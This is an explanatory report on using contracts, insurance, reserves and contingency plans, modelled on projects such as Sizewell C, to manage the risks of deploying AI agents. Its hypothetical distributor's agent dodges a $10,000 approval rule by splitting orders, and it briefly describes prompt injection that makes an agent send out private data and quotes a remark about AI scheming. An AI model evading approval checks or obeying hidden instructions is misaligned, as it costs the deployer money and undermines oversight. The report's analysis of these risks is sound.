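# Contracts, insurance and contingency plans as models for managing the risk of deploying AI

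## What large investments do about risk, and why AI deployment is compared with them

The people who finance power stations, bridges and tunnels use four tools to manage risk. They divide some losses among themselves by contract, buy insurance against others, hold money in reserve for overruns, and write a contingency plan that sets out what events trigger what actions and who may order them. Since at least 2018, insurers, consultants and researchers have proposed using the same tools for deployed AI. Their proposals mainly concern developers, which train AI models and offer them to others, and deployers, which use AI systems in their own businesses or products. Much of the recent interest is in AI agents, which take actions such as placing orders or running code rather than only producing text.

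Contracts and insurance transfer risk, so someone else pays if a loss occurs. With reserves and contingency plans, the company still bears the loss itself. A reserve gives it money to cover the loss, and a good plan may help it keep the loss small.

### How a power station divides its risks

Sizewell C, a nuclear power station under construction in Suffolk, England, should begin generating electricity in 2038. The UK government owns 44.9% of the project company, and the French utility EDF and three other investors own the rest. The National Audit Office's *Sizewell C* (2026), an audit for Parliament, describes in detail who pays if the work goes wrong.

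Before drafting a contract, the parties need a rule for who takes which risk. The law firm DFDL (2013) gave one in a presentation to Myanmar's attorney general's office. A risk goes to the party that can control it. If nobody can control it, it goes to the party that can insure it most cheaply. If nobody can insure it either, it goes to the party best able to bear the financial loss, often a government. Power Africa's *Understanding Power Project Financing*, a handbook by bankers, lawyers and officials, says that whoever takes a risk should receive something of matching value. An investor who takes more risk asks for a higher return, which raises the price of electricity.

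Under this rule, lenders want the construction contractor to pay for delay, because the contractor controls the pace of the work. According to Mondaq's *EPC contracts in the renewable energy sector* (2012), lenders usually require a fixed price, a fixed completion date, guarantees of output, and "liquidated damages", which are sums agreed in advance that the contractor owes for late or poor work. The owner often owes similar damages to the company that has agreed to buy the electricity. Taft's *Power Project Development* therefore advises owners to match the amounts in the two contracts, so that they can recover from the contractor what they pay the buyer. If an insured accident outside the contractor's control causes the delay, the insurer pays. If the accident is uninsured, a table by the construction-law blog Gravel2Gavel (2025) assigns the loss to the owner, unless the owner can pass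 it to the electricity buyer or a government.

At Sizewell C, the specialised manufacturers work for fixed prices, while the company pays the main civil and mechanical contractors their actual costs plus a fixed fee for overheads and profit. If the fee is £10 million, a contractor earns 10% on costs of £100 million but under 7% on costs of £150 million. An overrun therefore reduces the contractor's margin, but the company pays the extra costs.

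The company must hold commercial insurance against accidents. The government adds what the energy minister, Shanks (2025), called "top-up" insurance for certain circumstances in *Departmental Contingent Liability Notification*. The state pays 95% of these claims, with no upper limit, and the shareholders pay 5%. A promise to pay for losses above what private insurers cover is called a backstop.

The project also has a reserve. The company forecasts a construction cost of £38.2 billion, including an allowance for known risks. The government has written two higher figures into the company's licence, £40.5 billion and £47.7 billion. About half of the company's forecasts fall below the first, and about nine in ten fall below the second. The government and the investors have committed to fund the project up to £47.7 billion, so the £7.2 billion between the two figures serves as a reserve, although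 the money is promised, not already set aside. Investors and electricity consumers share any spending above £40.5 billion equally, so if the station costs £44.5 billion, each side bears £2 billion.

If spending exceeds £47.7 billion, a contingency plan applies. The company must first use its available cash and any money that shareholders still owe it, and look for private funds. The Secretary of State then decides whether to stop the project, put in public money or let the company spend more. Physical accidents need a separate document with the same elements. For example, one hydropower study published by the European Investment Bank covers the risk of dam failure and the preparation of an emergency plan together.

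Contracts, insurance and contingency plans have not kept nuclear stations on budget. The National Audit Office records that two earlier stations of the same design as Hinkley Point C in Somerset, one in France and one in Finland, each ran more than ten years late and cost four times the original estimate. These tools determine who pays for overruns, and a party that has paid once may refuse to do so again. At Hinkley Point C, EDF took the construction risk in return for a fixed electricity price. Costs there have roughly doubled, and the government concluded that other investors were unlikely to accept as much risk at a price it could afford. The tools also partly replace one another. The construction lawyer Cantrell observes that contracts matter more on data-centre projects as the available insurance shrinks relative to the value of the building.

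### Pooling, with an invented distributor

The example from here on is an invented company. Its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any real system's error rate.

A distributor lets an AI agent place 500,000 orders a year, averaging $2,000 each, for a total of $1 billion. One order in 5,000 goes wrong and costs $3,000, so the distributor loses $300,000 a year to about 100 routine errors. A severe failure costing $5 million has a 2% chance of happening each year, for an expected annual cost of $100,000. The distributor could also face kinds of failure that nobody has listed, but it can't calculate their expected cost without knowing what they are.

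Routine errors are easy to budget for. If they are independent, meaning that one wrong order does not make another more likely, their number varies by about 10 from year to year, the square root of 100. In roughly 19 years out of 20, the distributor will pay between $240,000 and $360,000. It places so many orders that its errors average out, as claims do in an insurance pool.

The severe failure has a lower expected cost but is much harder to cope with. The $100,000 is only an average, since the distributor pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $5 million in the other. It has about an 82% chance of going ten years without the event. Suppose that many such distributors pool their risks. With *n* members, each with a chance *p* of the loss, the expected number of losses is *np* and the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far a year's count strays from the average) is √(*np*(1−*p*)).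 The expected number of losses grows in proportion to the number of members, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

| Distributors in the pool | Expected cost of severe failures in a year | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $700,000 | 700% |
| 100 | $10 million | $7 million | 70% |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | $70 million | 7% |

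A pool of 10,000 distributors can predict its total losses fairly well, even though a single distributor can't predict its own. This depends on the members' losses being independent. If their agents share a defect, the losses are correlated and can arrive in the same week.

An insurer runs such a pool. Each member pays a premium, the price of the policy, which has to cover the member's share of expected losses, the insurer's expenses and profit, and the cost of the capital the insurer holds against a bad year. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that volatile losses need more capital. Two risks with the same expected loss can therefore carry quite different premiums.

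The retention is the part of a loss that the insured pays before the insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most that the insurer will pay. If a warehouse policy has a retention of $1 million and a limit of $10 million above it, then after a $4 million fire the owner pays $1 million and the insurer pays $3 million. After a $15 million fire, the insurer pays $10 million and the owner pays the other $5 million.

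Insurers leave part of a loss with the client, called a retention, partly because of moral hazard, the loss of care that follows when someone else bears the cost. They also inspect clients, make safety standards a condition of cover, and charge careful clients lower premiums. Any arrangement that shifts losses to someone else can create moral hazard. The National Audit Office calculates that private investors in Sizewell C would take out £9.73 billion in net cash if the station cost £40.5 billion, and £10.74 billion if it cost £47.7 billion. The investors still have a reason to hold costs down, because in the second case they put in more money, wait longer to get it back, and earn an annual return of about 11% instead of between 12% and 13%. The auditors could not establish that this incentive is strong enough.

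### Who makes the comparison with AI

The insurance consultant Prashanth Gangu made an early version of this comparison in a 2018 article for Harvard Business Review. He used natural disasters as a model for the risks of "intelligent devices", from industrial robots to refrigerators. He argued that companies could not protect themselves by insurance alone and also needed recovery plans for the worst case, spare systems, and ways to switch to manual control and recall faulty products. He also thought insurers' capital, about $700 billion in the United States, was too small to cover a global failure of connected devices. Gangu predicted that such risks would soon exceed those of natural disasters but did not estimate their size or likelihood, so the article is more useful as a list of precautions than as a forecast.

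Later writers turned from devices to the companies that train large models. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether those companies should have to carry insurance, as reactor operators, airlines and space-launch companies do. A 2025 review of this work, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, covers research on nuclear liability law as a precedent for AI catastrophes, and on nuclear and aviation incident reporting as a way to learn from smaller failures. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* continues the comparison with natural disasters, proposing catastrophe bonds for AI modelled on the ones investors buy for such disasters.

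Trout recalls that fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick, that property insurers paid for the first standards for electrical equipment, and that car insurers paid for crash ratings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to AI agents. Its 37 authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, several universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not every author endorses every claim. They argue that insurance for AI agents could reach limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, provided that insurers share incident data and agree on standards. They cite surveys in which some 60% of business leaders say they have slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, and over 90% want insurance designed for it. Lenders to a power station similarly hold back until someone has taken on each of the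 main risks.

Many of these writers have a financial interest in AI insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, although he completed the research behind his article before he joined, and insurers and brokers earn money from new lines of cover. This is a reason to trust their forecasts of demand somewhat less. It is a weaker reason to doubt their warnings about thin data and shared defects, since these make the product harder to sell.

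Comparing an AI agent with a reactor requires only that people can list what may go wrong, estimate at least roughly what it would cost and agree beforehand who will pay. AI is the easier case on some of these points. Trout notes that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses, known as red-teaming, which nobody can do with a nuclear plant. The distributor can also switch off its agent and place orders by hand, whereas the owners of a half-built power station have already spent billions of pounds on it.

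### What the tools depend on

Every party to a power project knows who the contractor is, and lenders check that it can pay. PwC's *Investing in Energy Transition Projects* says that the contractor must be large enough to cope with losses if it fails to deliver. At Sizewell C, an independent technical adviser also verifies the company's cost forecasts. The distributor knows who sold it the agent, but it may know much less about the developer of the underlying foundation model, on which many different products and deployers depend. Insurers often know even less. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see which models their clients run, for what purposes, or whether the safeguards that clients describe exist.

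These tools also depend on records of past losses. Sizewell C copies about 85% of Hinkley Point C's above-ground design, and its builders have had access to that project's confidential records of cost and progress. Insurers have no comparable record for AI, according to *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026). Trout thinks this complaint is overstated, since every new risk starts without a record and tests can supply some of the missing data. He worries more, with good reason, about how fast AI changes. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, so a loss record from two years ago describes much weaker systems. Tests are also better at measuring routine errors than rare failures. If the distributor runs 50,000 trial orders, it should find about ten routine errors, enough for a rough estimate of the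 rate. But a failure with a 2% chance of occurring in a year of live operation may never appear in such a trial unless the testers already suspect its cause.

Most of what can go wrong at a power station damages only that site. The main exception is a release of radiation, which private insurers cover only up to a limit. Software failures are not confined to one site. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' foundation models account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one of them could affect the distributor and its competitors at the same time. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also predicts disputes over how to define an "AI incident" for insurance purposes. If an agent makes the same mistake in 400 orders over three weeks, the distributor may have to pay one retention or 400, depending on whether the mistakes count as one incident.

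Finally, unlike storms, people adapt to precautions. Cyber insurers struggled for years with attackers who changed their methods to get past new defences. Trout expects less of this with AI, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators", which is a large exception. But a plan could also fail without any scheming by the AI. Suppose the distributor requires a manager's approval for any order above $10,000. A dishonest supplier who learns of the rule can send offers at $9,900. An agent told to keep the shelves full could split a large order into small ones, avoiding the check without anyone having intended to.

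## Which losses from an AI system can be insured

Private insurers accept some losses readily and refuse others at almost any price. The industry tells them apart using nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982, and which CSIS divides into three groups. The actuarial criteria determine whether an insurer can work out a price. Losses should happen by chance and often enough to count, the average and largest losses should be manageable, and the client should not know far more about the risk than the insurer does. The market criteria are an adequate premium and a limit high enough to be worth buying. The societal criteria are that public policy and the law allow the cover, which rules out a policy that pays for its owner's frauds even if an insurer could price it well.

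Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurers' think tank the Geneva Association, applied all nine criteria to generative AI. Their ratings, which they describe as subjective, were worst for the largest possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's lack of information. Insurers who know too little risk adverse selection, in which the riskiest clients are the keenest to buy. In their survey of 600 people who help to choose their companies' insurance, demand for insurance was higher among firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a severe failure.

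The losses CSIS cites show the problem with using an average loss. Air Canada lost C$812 over a false statement by its chatbot, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used a deepfake of its executives, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS treats these as one failure, a system confidently producing false content, but that description fits only the Air Canada case well. The Arup deepfake worked as the criminals intended, and the Anthropic case concerned copyright. An insurer would price these risks separately, as it does fire and theft, so it makes more sense to test particular failures for insurability than generative AI as a whole.

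Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, do this with a list of six criteria, condensed from Berliner's:

1. The loss happens by chance.
2. The insurer can estimate its probability and size.
3. One client's loss does not make another's more likely.
4. The loss has a ceiling.
5. Both sides can accept the premium.
6. The client does not intend the loss, or grow careless once insured.

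Independence, the third of the six criteria, is the hardest for AI losses to meet, though it is not a separate item among Berliner's nine. The six include no separate criterion for what the client knows and the insurer doesn't, so a type of loss can meet them all and still be hard to price for a particular client.

### Four failures

Suppose the distributor in the example also runs a chatbot, which wrongly tells a customer that a part fits a machine. The machine breaks and the distributor owes $20,000. Leung and colleagues rate false answers as meeting all six criteria. Errors average out over many answers, contracts and policy limits cap the damage, and several insurers already quote a price.

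Their rating for independence is generous, though. Errors are independent when they come from odd questions scattered among many companies. But if an update to the underlying model makes it misread a common type of parts catalogue, customers of many companies will get wrong answers in the same week. Leung and colleagues give this sort of fault as an example of foundation model failure. A wrong answer can therefore be easy or very hard to insure, depending on where the error came from.

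Model drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world changes but the model isn't updated. For example, a program that forecasts demand for heaters will do worse after a run of mild winters. Drift also passes all six tests. One reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) has covered it since 2018. The seller of an AI system guarantees its performance to customers and the reinsurer backs the guarantee, so both sides can measure performance against it. Jia and colleagues also consider older predictive systems easier to insure than generative ones, because the predictive systems do narrow, well-defined tasks.

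A model's performance will almost certainly decline somewhat through drift, and insurers do not normally pay for wear and tear. A loss from drift is a matter of chance only if the guarantee sets a standard that a well-maintained model would usually meet. Whether drift losses are independent of each other depends on the cause. For example, a pandemic that changes what people buy would make many demand forecasts inaccurate at once.

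Losses from an agent that exceeds its authority are harder to judge, and Leung and colleagues do not score them against the six criteria. Suppose the distributor's agent avoids the $10,000 approval rule by splitting an $80,000 order for heaters into nine smaller ones, and the distributor can't sell the stock. For the distributor, the loss is an accident if it did not know the agent was splitting orders. If managers had watched the agent do this for months and let it continue because the shelves stayed full, an insurer could fairly argue that they had accepted the risk. The maximum loss depends on how much the agent can spend before another system stops it.

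Nobody can yet say how often AI agents cause losses, because there are no records of past claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents into the types of loss in its model of agent risk. The incidents fitted these types well, which suggests that the model covers the main ways an agent could cost money. The paper states that this fit does not show how often agents will do so.

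A claim may also fail for lack of evidence. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) lists three things that current practice cannot reliably establish together: that the system had an enforceable limit, that surviving records show what it did and why, and that the client holds a policy covering the result. A payment system that rejects unapproved orders enforces a limit in a way that a sentence in the agent's instructions hardly does. The distributor's rule applied to each order but not to the total, so its insurer could dispute whether the agent had broken any limit.

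The failure of a shared foundation model meets the criteria of chance and intent, since clients don't choose when it happens or control the developer. Developers publish accounts of past failures, so an insurer can form some idea of the probability. But Leung and colleagues find that this risk fails the criteria of independence, ceiling and premium. The table gives their ratings for three of the failures. The agent column applies the same criteria to the distributor's case.

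| Criterion | False answer | Declining accuracy | Agent exceeding its authority | Shared model failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Met | Met | Met, unless the deployer knew | Met |
| Known probability and size | Met | Met | Doubtful | Partly met |
| Independence | Met | Met | Partly, as agents may share a flaw | Not met |
| Ceiling on the loss | Met | Met | Only with a firm spending limit | Not met |
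| Acceptable premium | Met | Met | Uncertain without loss data | Not met |
| No intent or carelessness | Met | Met | Open to dispute | Met |

### What insurers say they cover

A loss can pass these tests without anyone selling cover for it. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products to see what insurers claim to sell, using material public by May 2026. Fourteen of the products are policies or add-ons that name AI. Six are older types of policy, such as cyber insurance and liability insurance for directors. The other six are exclusions, which remove AI losses from a policy.

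This gives 1,430 combinations of threat and product. Three people separately assigned each combination one of four codes: affirmative cover, silent cover, excluded, or no public position. Affirmative cover means the policy names AI failures as something the insurer pays for. Silent cover means an older policy may cover AI failures because it neither names nor excludes them. AI models helped find sources but did not take part in the coding. When the three people could not settle a disagreement, they used the more cautious code.

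They found no position in 969 combinations, often because the product has nothing to do with the threat. Of the other 461, 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded.

Leung and colleagues acknowledge that these figures overstate the cover a company could count on. They code cover as affirmative if an insurer's product page mentions "hallucination", the usual word for a false answer from an AI, without seeing the contract. The contract may set a low limit or require safeguards that the client lacks. Leung and colleagues call the 52.7% an upper bound and expect a count based on actual contracts to be substantially lower.

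The choice of products raises the figure further. More than half of the 26 are in the study because they offer AI cover, and a small specialist's policy counts as much as an exclusion by a large insurer. One standard exclusion that any US insurer can adopt counts against only three threats, although its wording could apply to many more. Some threats also overlap. Prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds an AI system instructions disguised as ordinary text, has a general entry and a separate one for instructions hidden in documents or web pages. The percentages measure how widely insurers advertise AI cover, not what share of a company's losses they would pay.

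Leung and colleagues then sort the threats into four tiers:

- **Affirmatively insured.** Several insurers say that they cover these losses, which include false answers, drift, bias, copyright infringement and leaks of sensitive information.
- **Silent.** Whether an older policy pays depends on disputed wording. Losses from employees who use AI tools without permission are an example. Trout and colleagues expect silent cover to end in legal battles between insurers and clients.
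- **Excluded.** Some insurers have chosen not to carry these losses. Many are insurable in principle, since other insurers cover them.
- **Outside ordinary private insurance.** This tier holds three problems that have little in common.

One of these three is an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in the content that make the agent send out the data. Leung and colleagues advise removing one of those abilities before looking for insurance. Another is "AI-washing", in which a company makes false claims about its own AI. Liability insurers have always refused to pay for deliberate lies. The third is the failure of a shared foundation model, the only one that Leung and colleagues consider new.

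The tiers are not sharply separated. False answers are in the top tier, but several older policies don't mention them and some exclusions remove cover for them, so whether a client is covered depends on which policies it holds. Seven of the 26 products in the matrix claim to cover losses from an agent that misuses its tools or has too much freedom to act, although insurers have almost no record of such losses.

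A companion study, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, compares the same 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. According to Leung and colleagues' summary, the number of products covering a threat has little relation to how often the threat occurs. Seven products claim to cover drift, for which the study found no incidents. Only three claim to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

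This is good evidence that insurers did not choose what to cover by counting incidents, but weak evidence that drift is harmless. A deepfake fraud has a victim and often makes the news, while a company whose forecasts slowly get worse may never tell anyone, or even notice. It is also unclear from the incidents how many led to insurance claims or what those claims cost.

### A thousand firms and one model

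Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 firms like the distributor. Each has a 2% chance a year of a $5 million loss, and for simplicity the insurer pays all of it. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 20 losses a year, costing $100 million in total. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4 losses, which is about $22 million.

Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from one foundation model that they all use. Each firm has a 1% chance of a loss of its own, and there is a 1% chance that the model fails and every firm loses $5 million. The expected total barely changes, since each half contributes about $50 million, but the range of likely totals becomes much wider.

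| | Independent losses | Half the risk from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost in a year | $100 million | About $100 million |
| Cost in a typical year | About $100 million | About $50 million |
| Cost in the worst year of a hundred | About $155 million | About $5 billion |
| Standard deviation | $22 million | About $500 million |

In most years, the insurer with the shared model does better. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without a model failure, during which it would pay about $50 million a year in claims. If it set premiums from that record, it would charge half of what it needs, and nothing in the record would show the shortfall.

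The premium is too high for the same reason. To stay solvent in the bad year, the insurer needs about $4.9 billion beyond its expected claims. If investors want 6 cents a year for each dollar they put at risk, that adds nearly $300,000 to each firm's premium, on top of $100,000 for expected losses. If losses were independent, the same rate of return would add about $3,300 per firm.

Taking on more clients would not solve this. Let ρ be the correlation between any two firms' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. For *n* firms that each have a chance *p* of a loss, the standard deviation of the number of losses is √(*np*(1−*p*)(1+(*n*−1)ρ)). In the example with the shared model, ρ is about 0.5. But even a correlation of 0.01, which an insurer could easily miss, raises the standard deviation of the total cost from $22 million to $73 million. At that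 correlation, the standard deviation never falls below 70% of the expected cost, however many firms join.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has made the same point about real insurers. He told the Financial Times, according to the newsletter AI Central, that they could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from an AI developer's mistake. In the example, no single claim is above $5 million.

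An individual insurer can work out its maximum loss from a shared model by adding up the limits on its policies. Here they come to $5 billion, far more than the insurer probably holds. Silent cover makes the total hard to calculate, because the insurer doesn't know which of its older policies would have to pay. Leung and colleagues call the maximum loss unbounded because the number of clients keeps growing, but that is too strong for an individual insurer, whose policies have limits.

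### The CrowdStrike outage

A fault in one supplier's ordinary software can cause losses at many firms at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) gives a modelled estimate of $5.4 billion in direct losses to the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, so it benefits if companies take them seriously.

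Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10% to 20% of the total, between $0.54 billion and $1.08 billion. It based that share on past studies, not on claims after the outage, but Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the analytics firm CyberCube also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. Large companies had high retentions and low limits. Insurers' losses were limited mainly because their clients had so little cover, so the outage gives no reason to expect that insurance would pay for a similar AI failure.

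The outage also shows that a supplier's failure may harm only some of its customers. More than half of the Fortune 500 used CrowdStrike, but the outage disrupted only about a quarter of them. It affected every airline on the list, nearly three quarters of health-care companies and banks, and only 5% of manufacturers, according to Cyber Daily. The average loss was about $44 million per affected company. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives a range from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. Health care lost the most in total, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

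So the example in which every firm loses at once is extreme. If a model failure struck only a quarter of the 1,000 firms, it would cost $1.25 billion. Such failures would have to happen about once every 25 years for each firm to face the same risk as before. The standard deviation of the total annual loss would be about $245 million, which is half the earlier figure but still eleven times what it would be if the losses were independent.

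An AI failure could be better or worse than the CrowdStrike outage. People notice right away when a computer won't start, but a model may give slightly wrong answers for weeks before anyone notices. Jia and colleagues warn that losses can grow large when a failure persists. Parametrix itself advises insurers not to rely on the CrowdStrike outage alone when they model failures at other suppliers.

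### Spreading work over several models

Parametrix argues that insurers can manage this risk by covering clients in different industries that depend on different suppliers. Software companies suffered relatively little from the CrowdStrike outage because most of them run Linux, not Windows, on their cloud servers. An insurer could likewise make sure that its clients do not all use the same foundation model.

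Spreading the firms across different models helps only somewhat. Suppose the 1,000 firms divide equally among three models, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. One failure then costs about $1.7 billion instead of $5 billion, but at least one model fails in about 3% of years instead of 1%. The standard deviation of annual losses falls from $500 million to about $290 million. Bringing it back to $22 million would take about 1,000 models, one for each firm, but three providers account for most deployments.

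A client can also use several models itself. Leung and colleagues think this improves independence if the second model is a real substitute. If the distributor has tested the switch, a second model will keep it going through an outage. It helps less with wrong answers, because someone has to notice the errors before switching. If the distributor instead splits its orders evenly between the two models, a fault in either can hurt it, so it faces smaller losses twice as often. For an insurer whose clients all do this, a model failure costs the same as if half of them used one model and half used the other.

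All of this assumes that the models fail separately. Models from different developers may share errors if they learned from similar data, and companies often access them through the same software. One example is LiteLLM, an open-source tool that sits between a company's programs and the AI models they use. A company that uses LiteLLM to spread its work over four models still depends on one tool. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM in March 2026. LiteLLM was present in about 36% of cloud environments, and the attackers collected login credentials from thousands of organisations before anyone noticed.

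An insurer that wants to limit such losses has to ask its clients about shared tools as well as models. Most insurers do not yet do this. According to CSIS, a mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that insurers were collecting little data on whether their clients used AI at all.

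## Dividing losses by contract

Whether or not an insurer covers a loss, a company may be able to recover part of it from the firm that sold it the AI system. Leung and colleagues list vendor contracts as one way to deal with threats that insurance handles badly. The distributor buys its agent from a vendor, which may be the developer of the underlying model or another company that builds on it. Ideally, the vendor would owe the distributor as much for a faulty agent as the distributor owes its own customers under their contracts, but the large developers' standard terms provide far less.

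### What developers promise

A warranty is a promise about the quality of what someone sells. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive its models "as is", with no promise that the output is accurate or that the service will run without interruption. Customers must decide whether the output suits their purpose and must warn their own users to check factual claims. OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, where it warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, a newer version took effect in January 2026, so these details may have changed.

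Such a warranty would help the distributor if the documentation described an approval check that did not work. It would probably not help if the agent ordered 9,000 heaters when 900 would do, since vendors rarely promise good judgement in their documentation. In a 2025 benchmark, the contract-data company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre found a warranty of this kind in only 17% of AI contracts. They also found that 88% of AI vendors capped their liability and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

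An indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses the other party suffers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all promise to pay if an outsider sues a customer because a model's output infringes intellectual property, which makes them more generous than most vendors. Google Cloud and Anthropic also cover claims about their training data.

These indemnities have gaps. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* quotes a Google clause that limits the indemnity to paid use. Google Cloud covers only generally available versions of its Gemini models, and its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* still list Gemini 3.1 Pro as pre-release. Anthropic excludes claims arising from combining its output with other companies' technology, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar exclusion. An ordering agent combines a model with stock records, suppliers' websites and payment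 systems, so the model's developer could dispute many claims involving such an agent.

The indemnities also do not cover the $20,000 that the distributor owes for its chatbot's wrong answer about a machine part, because that claim does not involve intellectual property.

Customers give indemnities too. The May 2025 agreement required them to cover OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the applications they built. Anthropic asks for less. Its customers cover claims related to the data they enter and to uses that break its rules. Neither company's liability cap applies to these indemnities, so the distributor could owe a developer more over one lawsuit than the developer could ever owe it for a faulty agent.

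The newest clauses deal with AI agents. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for limiting and supervising those agents. ConductAtlas dates this change to 30 September 2026. It also reports that in October, Google Cloud extended its use restrictions to AI agents and barred customers from using them for high-risk activities.

There is a good argument for putting some of this responsibility on deployers. Project lawyers assign a risk to the party that can control it, and the distributor decides how much its agent may spend. But only the developer can change a model's tendency to split large orders into small ones. This rule would therefore divide an agent's losses between the two companies, while OpenAI's clause assigns them all to the customer.

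### The $5 million loss

Two further terms limit what a vendor pays even when it has clearly broken its contract. A liability cap sets the most that one party can owe the other. An exclusion of indirect loss rules out claims for knock-on losses such as missed profits. Anthropic caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's cap was the same in May 2025, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Google Cloud pays only for direct damage, up to an amount also tied to 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas. Some products have much lower caps. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* limit what it owes a merchant to $1,000 in total.

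The distributor pays its vendor $400,000 a year. Suppose the severe failure happens, and the $5 million loss consists of $3 million in unsellable stock, $1.5 million in lost profit on missed sales, and $500,000 for emergency purchases from other suppliers. Anthropic's terms exclude both lost profits and the cost of substitute goods, so similar terms would remove $2 million from the claim. The remaining $3 million is far above the cap.

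| Terms | Vendor pays | Distributor bears |
|---|---|---|
| "As is", and the vendor broke no promise | $0 | $5 million |
| Vendor in breach, cap of one year's fees | $400,000 | $4.6 million |
| Vendor in breach, cap of three years' fees | $1.2 million | $3.8 million |
| Vendor in breach, no cap, indirect loss excluded | $3 million | $2 million |

Under the usual cap, the distributor recovers at most 8% of its loss. To recover even that, it must persuade an arbitrator that the vendor broke a promise, which is difficult because the vendor promised little.

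Vendors have a strong reason to insist on a cap. The distributor's expected losses from routine errors and severe failures add up to $400,000 a year, the same amount it pays for the agent. A vendor that covered every loss would give back all its revenue in an average year, so it would have to charge at least twice as much. If a vendor had 1,000 such customers and one fault affected them all, it would owe $5 billion without a cap and $400 million with one.

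The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent failures. For example, a safeguard might cost the vendor $20,000 a year for each customer and halve the chance of a severe failure. It would reduce expected losses by $50,000, which is more than it costs. But the vendor bears at most 8% of a severe loss, so it would save only $4,000, while the distributor would save $46,000. The vendor might install the safeguard anyway to protect its reputation. Otherwise, the distributor could offer to pay for it, if it could check that the safeguard was in place.

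A service level, which is a promised standard of availability, would not help with this loss either, because an agent that orders the wrong heaters all month can still meet it. Even an outage might bring little compensation. Suppose the vendor promises that the agent will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, and credits 10% of the monthly bill if it misses the target. After a two-day outage, the distributor would receive about $3,300, although its agent normally places $5.5 million of orders in that time.

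A force majeure clause excuses a party that fails to perform because of events beyond its reasonable control. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives examples such as government action, earthquakes and power failures. Anthropic gives no examples, so it and its customers could disagree over whether a model's unexpected behaviour counts. Anthropic would rarely need that argument, since it makes few promises about how its models behave. It can also suspend the service, without owing anything for the consequences, if one of its suppliers cuts it off or new circumstances materially raise its costs.

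### Devices from large projects

Lenders to a power station would not accept terms like these. They usually want agreed damages for delay and a performance bond, in which a bank or insurer promises to pay the owner if the contractor fails to do its work. They also want step-in rights, which let them take over the project company's contracts and finish the job if it defaults. Most of these protections have some counterpart in AI, but the versions in use are weak.

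| Device in a large project | AI counterpart | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance bond | Performance guarantee that a reinsurer backs | Yes, since 2018, but not in Anthropic's or OpenAI's general terms |
| Agreed damages for delay | Credit on the bill after an outage | Yes, for many cloud services |
| Lender's right to step in | A copy of the model that the customer can run itself | Only for models whose developers release them for download |
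| Approved design | A fixed model version | Yes, but developers can retire it |
| Independent technical adviser | Audit rights | Partly: OpenAI's May 2025 agreement offered a yearly security report |
| Approval of design changes | Notice of changes | Partly: OpenAI promised notice of updates that materially reduce what a service can do |

A fixed version is probably the most useful of these to the distributor, because last month's tests still describe a model that hasn't changed. Developers sell dated versions for this reason, but neither Anthropic's general terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires the company to keep one available. Distributors have even less protection with pre-release products. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* allow the company to change or withdraw such products without notice, and exclude them from service levels and indemnities.

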